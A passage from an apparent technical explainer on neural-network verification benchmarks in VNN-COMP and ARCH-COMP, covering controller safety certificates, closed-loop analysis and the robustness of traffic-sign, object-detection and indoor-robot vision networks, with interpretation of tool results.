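| NeuralSAT | – | 6 + 6 | 59 + 1 | – |
| CORA | – | 5 + 6 | 59 + 1 | – |
| NNV | 0 + 9 | 1 + 4 | 59 + 1 | 18 + 1 |
| N2v | – | 0 + 6 | 53 + 1 | 23 + 16 |
| SobolBox | – | 0 + 6 | 59 + 1 | – |
| nnenum | – | 0 + 3 | 59 + 1 | – |
| Bright | – | – | 59 + 1 | – |
| ACT | – | 3 + 6 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 + 6 | 14 + 1 | – |

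### What a certificate has to satisfy

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If it is one metre from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Braking to a stop from speed v takes v²/4 metres, or 25 metres at this speed, so a useful rule has to keep the distance d to the wall at or above v²/4. A controller that brakes fully whenever d falls to v²/4 will never break the rule.

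A safety certificate expresses such a rule as a function h, and the safe set contains every state x with h(x) ≤ 0. For the cart, h = v²/4 − d. Let x⁺ be the next state, after the controller has acted and the machine has moved for one time step. The verifier has to prove two conditions for every state in a bounded region that contains the safe set:

- Constraint satisfaction: if h(x) ≤ 0, the machine is not in a forbidden state.
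- Forward invariance: if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(x⁺) ≤ 0.

A machine that starts in the safe set is then still there after one step and, by the same argument, after any number of steps.

These conditions do not require the machine to get anywhere. A drone that should hover at one spot must also return there after a gust of wind, and for this engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

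V(x⁺) < V(x) for every state x other than the target.

If this holds for all states with V(x) below some number c, and no step from these states leaves the region the verifier has examined, then any run that starts in this set stays in it and approaches the target.

A proposer can turn either kind of condition into an ordinary query by chaining the controller, a model of the machine's motion and the certificate into one network. This network takes the state x as input and outputs values such as V(x) and V(x⁺). The verifier then looks for a state that violates the condition.

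### A drone that returns to hover

LSNC-ReLU concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are its horizontal position, height and tilt, and the rate at which each changes. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained its controller and Lyapunov function with CT-BaB, a method that prepares networks for verification by using branch and bound during training.

Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which leaves out the area around the target. This makes the proof easier. Suppose, for example, that each step halves a one-dimensional state, so x⁺ = 0.5x, and that V(x) = x². V falls everywhere except at 0. On a piece from a to b, a verifier that bounds V(x) and V(x⁺) separately gets V(x⁺) ≤ 0.25b² and V(x) ≥ a², so it can prove the decrease only if b < 2a. The pieces therefore have to shrink as they approach 0, and no finite number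 of them reaches it, but a few are enough to cover a ring with a positive inner limit.

The ring also makes the query harder because it limits the value of V rather than the inputs. The verifier has to start from a box that contains the ring and split it. For each piece, it must show either that the whole piece lies outside the ring or that V falls throughout the piece.

Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties on this benchmark, and both solved all 80 instances. α,β-CROWN took 12.8 to 16.0 seconds per proof and Vibecheck took 9.4 to 11.6. NNV came next with nine counterexamples, or 11% of the instances. Ladner and colleagues list 275 parameters for the network, fewer than for any other application benchmark, so the difficulty comes from the property, which covers a wide region and compares two values that depend on each other.

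The α,β-CROWN team chose time limits that add up to 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per instance. The result shows only which tools are fast enough to meet those limits. An engineer who certifies a controller once could easily allow an hour, and some of the other tools might then succeed.

In each of the 12 refuted rings, the tools found a state that breaks the condition. Because the rings are random, these 12 may extend beyond the area for which the team trained the controller. If they don't, the certificate is invalid there and the controller needs more training. The 68 proofs also don't certify the whole set, because random rings can leave gaps. An engineer would instead choose rings that together cover every value of V from a small inner limit up to c.

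### Safety certificates over the whole state space

Cersyve tests the two conditions on h for common control tasks with two to six state variables. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University proposed the benchmark, and they stress that the conditions must hold everywhere in a bounded state space, whereas even the ACAS Xu properties cover only part of the state space.

The proposers describe nine tasks and provide two networks for each, a pre-trained certificate and a version they tuned further. The 2026 edition has 12 networks, so it probably covers six of the tasks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, proving half of the properties and refuting the other half. In the list of run times, each group of four instances has two refutations followed by two proofs, which is consistent with the pre-trained certificates failing and the tuned ones holding.

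If that reading is right, the benchmark shows verification helping developers build a correct component. The full cersyve software includes verification-guided training, in which developers correct a certificate where it fails until the verifier can prove it. A developer could use the same procedure on a new controller, as long as each round of verification is fast. α,β-CROWN took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds per proof, which is fast enough for networks of this size (1,000 to 4,000 parameters).

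SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other instances, so every proof needed either splits or better bounds than SuperSimple computes. Only three tools proved the hardest instance: α,β-CROWN in 2.8 seconds, Vibecheck in 10.6 and NeuralSAT in 87.3, which is close to the average time limit of about 90 seconds.

The number of state variables is probably the main obstacle to verifying controllers for more complex machines. Dividing the range of each variable into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but a trillion for the 12 state variables of a drone that moves in three dimensions. Verifiers can avoid checking most of these boxes, but results with six variables are still weak evidence of how well they would handle 12.

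A proof also does not guarantee that the certificate is useful. If h is positive in every state, the safe set is empty and both conditions hold trivially. A developer therefore has to measure how much of the normal operating range the safe set covers. Computing h takes one pass through a small network, so software can also monitor it while the machine is running and hand over to a simpler controller if the state approaches the edge of the set. The invariance proof then has to cover the simpler controller as well, since its actions determine what happens next.

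### When the model of the drone is only approximate

The drone's equations contain sines and cosines of its tilt. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark replaces these equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so verifiers don't have to bound any other nonlinear function. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation rather than to the original equations.

How much of the guarantee survives depends on the size of the error. Suppose that V falls by at least δ at each step in the imitation, that the drone's true next state differs from the imitated one by at most ε, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

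V(true next state) ≤ V(x) − δ + L·ε.

If L is 4 and ε is 0.01, the error can raise V by as much as 0.04 at each step. In a ring where δ is 0.1, V still falls by at least 0.06. Closer to the target, where δ might be 0.02, V could rise. The drone provably gets near its hovering position but may wander within a small area around it. That is acceptable for many purposes, provided the engineer knows how large the area is.

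This calculation needs a proven limit on ε that holds for every state in the region, because tests on sample states can miss the largest error. The proposers' description gives no such limit. Finding one means comparing a ReLU network with the original sines and cosines, which is the same kind of query that makes the power-grid benchmark hard. The benchmark leaves this work out by replacing the sines and cosines with the network.

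Cersyve probably has the same gap. Some of its tasks have nonlinear dynamics, but Ladner and colleagues list only fully connected layers, skip connections and ReLUs in its networks.

The original equations are also approximations. Wind, worn motors and a weak battery change how a drone responds, and the controller relies on a state estimated from imperfect sensors. An engineer can include these effects in ε but has to measure their size in flight, so the final argument combines a proof with statistical evidence. A certificate that holds only for a very small ε may fail on the real drone even though the proof is correct.

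### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The LinearizeNN benchmark involves a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway at a steady speed. Such a controller is hard to verify directly because an image has thousands of pixels and no simple formula describes which images the camera can produce. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who proposed the benchmark, use a network from earlier research that joins an image generator to the controller.

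The generator produces an image of the view from a given position, and the controller responds to that image. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that account for changes in the surroundings.

The proposers want to replace the controller with simple linear formulas, each valid in its own region of inputs. For an input vector x and controller output Y, every query has the form

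A·x + b + l ≤ Y ≤ A·x + b + u.

The matrix A and the vector b define the linear formula, and l and u are the margins of error. In an invented example, the steering command in one region always lies within 0.1 of −0.5p − 1.2θ, where p is the distance from the centre line and θ is the heading error. An engineer who has proven this can analyse the aircraft's motion in that region using the formula and the margin instead of the network.

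Version 1 of VNN-LIB couldn't compare an output with an expression in the inputs, so the proposers added a skip connection, which copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output. The verifier then only has to compare the result with fixed numbers.

Nine tools gave the correct answer on all 60 instances, 59 true and one false. SuperSimple proved 14 of the 59, so most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds. The regions are small enough for splitting to work quickly. On the last 15 instances, none of the nine tools took more than 42 seconds, though the time limits average 900 seconds per instance.

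Eight of these nine tools produce proofs. The ninth, SobolBox, searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that the property holds if neither violates it. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, since a search can miss the true extreme. Its answers here are still not proofs, although the search evidently worked well with four inputs and agreed with the eight sound tools.

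The refuted instance means that the controller departs from the linear formula by more than the margin somewhere in that region, not that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The engineer can widen the margin or divide the region and try again. Wider margins make the proof easier but the formula less useful, so the value of the 59 proofs depends on how tight their margins are.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the four input ranges, but a real camera may record rain on the lens, a parked vehicle or fresh paint that the generator never learned to reproduce. To rely on the result at an airport, a developer would have to show that real images are close to generated ones and that the controller reacts similarly to both. The verifier cannot provide this evidence, although it does remove much of the uncertainty about the controller itself.

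### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when the vehicle ahead is too close. The benchmark of this name first appeared in 2026. It has 50 properties for a single network, with about 100 seconds per instance, and is available only in version 2 of the VNN-LIB format. Ladner and colleagues publish no description of the properties. The benchmark's full name includes "non linear", and version 2 allows nonlinear terms, so the properties may well involve something like braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

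α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, and Vibecheck and PyRAT answered 49 each. The three disagree, however. α,β-CROWN refuted 16 properties and gave the other 34 as proven, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Each of them must have found a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as true, yet no tool received a penalty.

This can happen under the 2026 rules. The organisers run the network on every counterexample. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool earns full points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. In the disputed case, the worst output therefore probably lies almost exactly on the limit.

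If the output were a distance in metres, a tenth of a millimetre would make no difference on the road. An engineer can avoid disputes over such small differences by adding a margin to the requirement, for example 10.1 metres when 10 are enough. A proof with that margin is more useful than one that depends on rounding.

About a third of the properties are false. Without their definitions, we can't tell whether a refutation reveals a dangerous acceleration, a harmless difference from a formula, or something in between. The result does show that three tools can handle a new kind of specification in its first year, after their developers had only a few weeks to prepare.

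### From one decision to many

Bounding a controller's output for one range of inputs does not establish where the machine will go. A verifier can compute the range of possible next states, use it as the new input range, and repeat, but small inaccuracies accumulate.

For example, a controller might push a value x towards 0 by subtracting half of it at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of 0 after ten steps. If the verifier supplies only the range of the controller's action, −0.5 to 0.5, adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. This range is too wide because it includes impossible cases, such as x = 1 together with an action of +0.5. Repeating the calculation multiplies the range by 1.5 each time, so after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58, and the analysis wrongly suggests that the controller may be unstable.

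A LinearizeNN-style statement avoids this by keeping the connection between the state and the action. If the verifier proves that the action is always within 0.01 of −0.5x, the next state is within 0.01 of 0.5x. The range shrinks from 1 to 0.51, then to 0.265, and settles near 0.02.

The shape used to enclose the set of possible states causes errors too. Suppose the possible states form a square and the machine's motion turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new box after every step like this, the width grows 32-fold in ten steps, although the true set never changes size. Tools for closed-loop analysis therefore use more flexible shapes, which take longer to compute. They can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately, which requires many more runs.

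### ARCH-COMP: following the whole loop

Researchers compare such tools in ARCH-COMP, a yearly event at a workshop on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems (hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches). Its category for neural controllers reached its eighth edition in 2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the category in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* as a friendly competition that complements VNN-COMP, and they do not rank the results.

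Four tools took part in 2026, after five in 2025, on the same 12 problems:

- CORA, which also competes in VNN-COMP, follows sets of states with polynomial zonotopes, shapes whose edges can curve. It first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA checks that run again with sets of states, because rounding errors make a plain simulation unreliable as proof.
- CROWN-Reach comes from the developers of α,β-CROWN. It bounds the network with their method and the machine's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed margin of error. It then splits the starting set where the result is too loose.
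- JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the motion with zonotopes for the network. Its developers rewrote much of the Taylor-model code for 2026, after changes to the Julia programming language had slowed the old version, and report notable gains on some problems.
- immrax uses interval methods and linear bounds. It assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the problems specify a controller that acts at fixed intervals, so its answers concern slightly different systems.

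*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) had already reported speedups of up to a factor of ten over the previous year, for example for JuliaReach on one version of the TORA problem, in which a controller has to steady a cart on a spring by swinging a weight inside it.

Three of the 12 problems illustrate closed-loop requirements. The number of decisions is the duration divided by the time between actions.

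| Problem | Controller | Requirement | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Five layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | 50 |
| TORA, ReLU version | Three hidden ReLU layers | Keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds | 20 |
| Unicycle model of a car | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | Reach a small target area within 10 seconds | 50 |

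The cruise control problem covers the same subject as the VNN-COMP benchmark, but Sasaki and colleagues do not connect the two. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another vehicle, at a speed of 30 to 30.2, presumably in metres per second. The vehicle ahead starts slightly faster, then suddenly brakes. The required distance between them is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the car's current speed, or about 52 metres at the start.

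This requirement is easy to meet. The braking vehicle covers about 21 metres less in 5 seconds than it would have at constant speed, but it starts slightly faster than the car behind. If the car behind ignored the braking and held its speed, it would still be at least 67 metres back after 5 seconds and would break the rule only after about six and a half. A proof for 5 seconds therefore shows that the network doesn't speed up dangerously, but it is weak evidence that the network brakes when it should. An engineer would want a longer period, a smaller starting distance or harder braking by the vehicle ahead, and each of these could make the analysis more difficult.

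The starting sets are narrow as well. The unicycle begins within a square 0.05 units wide, with a heading known to within 0.01 radians. Covering a square of one unit by one unit and every heading would take about 250,000 runs with starting sets of this size, for a single small range of speeds. The problem does include some model error, a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. The LSNC-ReLU proofs leave out this kind of allowance.

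Another problem, VerticalCAS, comes close to the encounter analysis that ACAS Xu lacks. Its nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, produce climb or descent advice for a pilot every second, to avoid coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft. The only inputs are relative altitude, climb rate and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated.

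This is difficult because there are so many possible futures. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations. Over ten such seconds there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of choices, and a tool has to follow them all or merge them into larger, less precise sets. If a set of states crosses the boundary between two advisories, the tool has to follow both. The model also simplifies the encounter by having the other aircraft fly straight towards the first without manoeuvring.

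Certificates and closed-loop analysis can complement each other. A certificate covers unlimited time, but developers must find a suitable function and prove that it meets the required conditions throughout a region. Closed-loop analysis needs no such function and can work with the original equations, but it covers only a limited time and a limited set of starting states. For the unicycle, an engineer could use a closed-loop tool to prove that the car reaches the target area within 10 seconds, then use a certificate to prove that it stays in a safe set containing that area.

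## Traffic signs, object detectors and camera motion

Most of the controllers above receive a few numbers that describe a machine's state. A road vehicle or an indoor robot often has to get such numbers from a camera, through a neural network that recognises what is in the image. Five VNN-COMP benchmarks test such networks. One tests traffic sign classifiers, three appear to test object detectors, and MetaRoom tests an indoor robot's vision when its camera moves slightly.

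The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on each, according to Ladner and colleagues. No other tool solved more instances on any of the five.

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Proven | Refuted | Open | Average time limit | Tools with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs recognition | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 seconds | 3 |
| YOLO | up to 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 300 seconds | 5 |
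| CCTSDB-YOLO | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 | about 350 seconds | 4 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 hour | 5 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 | about 210 seconds | 10 |

α,β-CROWN solved 246 of the 262 instances, or 94%. On the traffic signs and the Collins Aerospace benchmark, however, all 42 of its answers are counterexamples. The solved rates of 80% and 100% there measure how well the tool finds faults, and the networks failed every property that it could decide.

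### Traffic signs

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara proposed the traffic-sign benchmark. They trained three classifiers on photographs of 43 kinds of German road signs, and chose binarised networks because these suit vehicles with limited computing power and energy.

In a binarised network, the weights, the values that pass between layers, or both can only be −1 or +1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, so a processor can replace multiplication with comparing and counting. A binary weight also takes one bit instead of the usual 32. The largest of the three networks has 2,368 ordinary parameters and about 1.77 million binary ones, which fit into 222 kB instead of 7.1 MB.

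The networks for images of 64 by 64 and 48 by 48 pixels classify 96.5% and 95.3% of the German test images correctly. The third network takes images of 30 by 30 pixels, has only binary parameters and classifies 81.5% correctly. Eraşcu and Postovan also tested the two better networks on the Belgian and Chinese signs that have a German equivalent. Accuracy there fell to between 81.5% and 88.2%.

The properties are local. For each network, the proposers picked three random test images and required the classification to stay the same when every pixel value could change by up to ε. They set ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Nine images and five values of ε make 45 instances, which at 480 seconds each use up exactly the six hours.

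Ladner and colleagues do not list ε for each instance, but it is fairly clear from the run times. Among the last 15 instances, every fifth one is open, starting with instance 30. α,β-CROWN refuted the four instances after each open one, each faster than the one before. After instance 30, for example, it took 4.5, 2.7, 2.3 and 1.8 seconds. This pattern fits an ordering in which each group of five covers one image, from ε = 1 up to ε = 15, because a larger region contains more counterexamples and the search finds one sooner. Nine images would then account for all nine open instances in the benchmark.

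If this reading is right, each of the nine images has a counterexample in which no pixel value changes by more than 3, about 1% of the brightness range. A person would hardly notice the difference. Nine images are a small sample, but if only 70% of the test images had such a counterexample, all nine would have one about 4% of the time.

These counterexamples are evidence of a weakness against someone who can alter the image data, but much weaker evidence about ordinary driving. Noise in a camera's sensor may well change pixel values by 3, but those changes are random, while a counterexample combines thousands of small changes that all push the network towards the same mistake. The proposers mention partly covered signs as a difficulty in real traffic, but the properties don't test for them. A property about covered signs would let a block of pixels take any value and keep the rest of the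 image fixed.

A developer should also round each counterexample to whole pixel values and check that the network still fails.

### Why binarised networks are hard to bound

The sign function converts positive values between layers to +1 and negative ones to −1. Bound propagation can handle unstable ReLUs much better than unstable sign neurons.

If a ReLU neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, two straight lines can enclose the function while staying within 0.005 of each other, and they get closer as the input range narrows. A sign neuron can output either −1 or +1 over the same range, so its bounds are 2 apart. Narrowing the range doesn't help unless the range no longer includes 0. A very small ε therefore makes fewer sign neurons unstable, but each one that remains unstable adds as much uncertainty as before.

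The uncertainty then spreads quickly. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 1,000 values of −1 or +1, of which only 50 are unstable. If the other 950 are as random as coin tosses, their sum is typically about 30 above or below 0. The 50 unstable values can move the total by up to 50 in either direction, which is usually enough to change its sign, so the share of unstable neurons rises from 5% in one layer to about 90% in the next. A trained network is less random than coin tosses, but the bounds on its final scores can easily become useless in the same way.

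Splitting a sign neuron fixes its output to a single number, which removes all of its uncertainty. The difficulty is that thousands of neurons can need splitting.

Sign functions also make it harder to search for counterexamples. The usual search calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, then moves all the pixels in the most harmful direction. A sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so this calculation gives 0 and the search has no direction to follow. Developers who train binarised networks face the same problem, and they usually solve it by calculating as if the function sloped upwards for inputs near 0. A search for counterexamples can do the same.

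This probably explains why the tools differ so much here. Vibecheck refuted 22 properties and PyRAT one, and no other tool gave a correct answer. On instances 30 to 44, Vibecheck took between 12 and 94 seconds for each counterexample it found, while α,β-CROWN never needed more than 5.5 seconds. α,β-CROWN sometimes searched for longer on other instances, taking 246 seconds on instance 26.

α,β-CROWN found no counterexamples for the nine open instances, and its bounds were too loose for a proof. A longer time limit might produce a few more counterexamples but probably no proofs.

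A Boolean logic solver might do better on the network for images of 30 by 30 pixels, whose parameters are all binary. If the network's internal values are binary too, most of its computation amounts to a large logical formula, which such a solver can work on directly. The descriptions of the 13 tools don't mention translating networks into logical formulas. NeuralSAT borrows its search strategy from logic solvers but still relies on numerical bounds, and it got no correct answers on this benchmark.

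### When an object counts as detected

A classifier assigns one label to an image, but a detector reports which objects are in the image and where they are, so "the answer stays the same" needs a more careful definition for detectors.

YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of detectors that process the whole image in a single pass. The α,β-CROWN team built its benchmark from the second version, replacing the large part of the network that extracts features from the image with a much smaller one. The reduced network takes 52 by 52 pixel colour images and divides each into a grid of 13 by 13 cells. It proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total, and describes each with 25 numbers that give its position, a confidence score and the class of the object.

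According to Kaulen and colleagues, the property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. A counterexample is an allowed image for which no box meets this condition.

Requiring at least one box to detect the object complicates the proof, because different boxes may detect it in different parts of the region. Suppose that a single number x between −0.3 and 0.3 describes the change to the image, that box A has confidence 0.5 + x and box B has confidence 0.5 − x, and that the threshold is 0.4. Either box's confidence can fall to 0.2, so neither box alone is enough to prove the property. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, box A's confidence is at least 0.5 in the upper half and box B's is at least 0.5 in the lower half, which proves the property.

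This definition leaves out how accurately the box is placed. Engineers usually measure placement by intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 3 pixels too far right, the two share 70 pixels and cover 130, which gives 0.54.

A verifier can easily underestimate this number. Suppose a change to the image can move the predicted box by up to 3 pixels left or right without changing its size. If the verifier bounds the left and right edges separately, it must allow for the left edge moving 3 pixels right while the right edge moves 3 pixels left. The box would then be only 4 pixels wide, and the ratio would fall to 0.4. A requirement of at least 0.5 holds for every real position of the box, but the verifier cannot prove it from the separate bounds.

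The definition also doesn't penalise false detections. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every cell would satisfy the property for every image that contains one, but a car that relied on it would brake constantly. The property applies to the network's raw output, so a proof does not cover the software that later merges overlapping boxes into one, and that software might keep a different box from the one the proof is about.

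### A small detector with 66 proofs

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the reduced YOLO's 72 instances. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, which does not branch, proved only eight, so most of these proofs needed branching or better bounds than SuperSimple computes.

No tool refuted any of the properties. The proposers used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it and makes counterexamples rarer. They also penalized large weights, which tends to make a network easier to verify. The traffic-sign description mentions neither measure. The two benchmarks thus differ in training as well as in network type, so the sign function may not explain all of the difference between 66 proofs and none.

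The 66 proofs guarantee that the detector does not lose the object under small changes to 66 particular images. A driver-assistance system needs this property. However, the images are very coarse. If 52 pixels span a 60-degree view, a 70 cm road sign is less than one pixel wide at 50 metres. The original YOLOv2 is a much larger network and usually takes images of 416 by 416 pixels, which have 64 times as many inputs.

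As with NN4Sys, the lack of refutations leaves open whether the verifiers could find a detector's mistakes.

### Two varying inputs in CCTSDB-YOLO

CCTSDB is a Chinese collection of road-sign photographs, and this benchmark has two detectors with about 100,000 parameters each. Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV) solved all 39 instances, proving 11 properties and refuting 28 (72%).

Only two inputs vary in each instance, so verifiers can split the input ranges, as they do for ACAS Xu. This probably explains why NNV solved the whole benchmark but got no correct answer on the reduced YOLO, where thousands of pixels can change at once.

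Ladner and colleagues have no description from the proposers, so the meaning of the two numbers is uncertain. They could be the horizontal and vertical position of a sticker or a patch of shadow. If so, the counterexamples would be unusually useful, because a developer could put a sticker in the same place on a real sign and photograph it. A counterexample that spreads small changes over thousands of pixels is much harder to reproduce physically.

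A problem with only two inputs may not need a verifier. If the inputs are whole pixel positions in a 64 by 64 image, for example, there are only 4,096 cases, and a developer can run the detector on all of them. Verification becomes necessary when the inputs can take any value within a range, as the brightness and angle of a shadow can.

### The Collins Aerospace detector

The Collins Aerospace benchmark is much closer in size to a practical detector. Its network has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, which would fit a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. If the view is again 60 degrees wide, a sign 70 cm across would be eight or nine pixels wide in such an image at 50 metres.

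The organisers have not published a description of this benchmark either. It is probably a version of Collins YOLO robustness, from *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. If so, its properties concern how a detector responds to changes in the image, like those of the reduced YOLO. Collins's other benchmark, the maintenance predictor, has at most 800 inputs.

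The six instances have an average time limit of an hour. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and N2v refuted all six, and NNV refuted two. How serious these failures are depends on the size of the changes that cause them. An engineer would be more concerned about a detector that loses an object after a 1% change in brightness than about one that loses it only after a 20% change.

The six refutations don't show whether verifiers can prove anything about a network of this size. Searching for a counterexample means running the network repeatedly and calculating gradients, which takes about as much computation as training it on a few images. A proof requires bounds that hold over the whole input region. With linear relaxation, a bound on one neuron can have a coefficient for every input. For 1.2 million inputs at four bytes each, that is about 4.8 MB per bound, so a 24 GB graphics card could hold about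 5,000 bounds if it stored nothing else. A detector for images of this size has far more neurons than that. Convolutional layers reduce the problem because a neuron in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of its coefficients are 0, but the patches grow in later layers.

Some developers therefore offer a statistical guarantee for large networks. NNV and N2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which draws conclusions from random samples. In a simple version, the tool applies 999 random changes to an image, one at a time, and records the detector's lowest confidence. The chance that one more random change gives a lower confidence is at most 1 in 1,000. The calculation takes little compute and works for networks of any size.

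This guarantee covers only random changes. A detector can pass many random trials and still have a counterexample that a directed search finds. On this benchmark, NNV searched for counterexamples by trying a fixed number of sampled inputs and refuted only two of the six properties. N2v, from the same university, follows gradients to find harmful changes and refuted all six. The statistical guarantee may be the more relevant one for sensor noise, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that nobody can fool the detector.

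### A camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre

MetaRoom tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign recorded rooms as dense 3D point clouds, from which they can calculate the image a camera would take from any position. The classifiers are convolutional networks with four or six layers that sort images of 56 by 32 pixels into 20 classes.

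α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each solved 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 properties and refuting 6. Four more tools solved at least 96. Even nnenum, which ran without a graphics card, solved 52.

The movements are extremely small, however. The proposers give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as example radii. The first is a hundredth of a millimetre, about how much a 10-centimetre aluminium bracket expands when it warms by 4 or 5 °C. If the image's 56 columns of pixels span 60 degrees, each column covers a little over one degree, more than 4,000 times the rotation.

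A robot driving at half a metre per second covers the radius, a hundredth of a millimetre, in 20 microseconds. It moves about 17 millimetres, or 1,700 times the radius, between consecutive frames of a camera that takes 30 images per second.

Many small proofs could feasibly cover one metre of movement in a straight line. Each proof covers 0.02 millimetres, so the metre takes 50,000 proofs, or about 14 hours at one second per proof. But a robot can also move sideways and turn, and covering one square metre of floor at every heading would take about 1.8 quadrillion proofs at these radii, even if each proof could cover all three kinds of movement at once. Any practical use therefore requires larger radii.

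The radii are so small partly because of how the benchmark describes the movement. Each instance has one movement in one direction, so a single number determines the whole image. The proposers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during this movement, and the verifier has to consider every image within those limits.

Suppose that ten pixels lie along the edge of a dark door against a light wall, and that the movement turns all ten from light to dark together. Only two patterns occur, all light or all dark. But the limits apply to each pixel separately, so they allow 1,024 patterns of light and dark, as well as every shade of grey in between. As the movement gets larger, more edges cross from one pixel to the next, and the verifier has to consider more images that no camera in the room could take.

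LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, avoids this by making the image generator part of the network, so that only four numbers vary. The same approach would reduce MetaRoom's varying inputs from 5,376 to one, but the verifier would then have to bound the image calculation, which picks the nearest point in the cloud for each pixel. That choice changes abruptly as the camera moves, much like the output of a sign function, so the calculation could also be hard to bound.

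The extra images make the proofs stronger than necessary, but they make the refutations harder to interpret. In each of the six refuted instances, the network classifies the original image correctly and misclassifies some image within the limits, but that image may not match any camera position. A developer can check whether the network also misclassifies real images by calculating them at many points along the movement and running the network on each, which is easy because only one number varies. Either way, the change that alters the answer is so small that the network must be close to a mistake in these six views.

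For the other 93 views, the proofs show that a hundredth of a millimetre of vibration in the camera mount cannot change the classification, provided that the proposers' pixel limits are correct and the light and furniture stay as they were in the recording.

### What has changed since 2023

CCTSDB-YOLO, the Collins detector and MetaRoom were unscored in the 2023 competition. By 2026 all three counted towards the ranking, and MetaRoom had enough votes for the regular track. Evidently, enough verifiers can now process these networks for the competition to compare them.

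The problems have changed much less. The organisers still label the traffic-sign, YOLO, CCTSDB-YOLO and MetaRoom benchmarks with the year 2023, so tool developers have had about three years to prepare for them. The 2023 edition also included Carvana U-Net, a network that marks the pixels belonging to a car. Only α,β-CROWN produced a result on it, proving 39 properties. The network is not among the thirty benchmarks of 2026.

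The fixed radius now limits what MetaRoom can show, because seven tools solve at least 96% of its instances. An engineer who wants to use such a classifier on a moving robot needs to know how far the camera can move before the proofs fail. The proposers could find this out without new networks by increasing the radius for each view until the best tools run out of time. Even if the largest provable movement were a tenth of a millimetre, the camera would move about 170 times that far between two frames.

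## How instances are chosen, and what the solved rates can show

MetaRoom's 99% solved rate depends heavily on the tiny radius its proposers chose, and every benchmark involves similar choices. α,β-CROWN left 17 of 2,355 instances (0.7%) unsolved on the 18 application benchmarks, compared with 190 of 930 (20%) on the seven image-classification research benchmarks. Practical networks are unlikely to be that much easier to verify than research networks, so the choice of instances probably explains part of the difference.

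### The application benchmarks side by side

The table orders the application benchmarks by the number of inputs that vary. It shows α,β-CROWN's results, because no other tool solved more instances on any of them. "Proven" is a share of all instances, and a dash marks figures that Ladner and colleagues do not give. The table also has a dash for YOLO's parameter count. They list 22,000 to 37 million parameters, but the benchmark has a single network, and the range probably comes from the NN4Sys row.

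| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved | Proven | Tools that solved everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 2 | 100,000 | 351 s | 100% | 28% | 4 |
| Cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 90 s | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 900 s | 100% | 98% | 9 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 75% | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 27 s | 100% | 85% | 2 |
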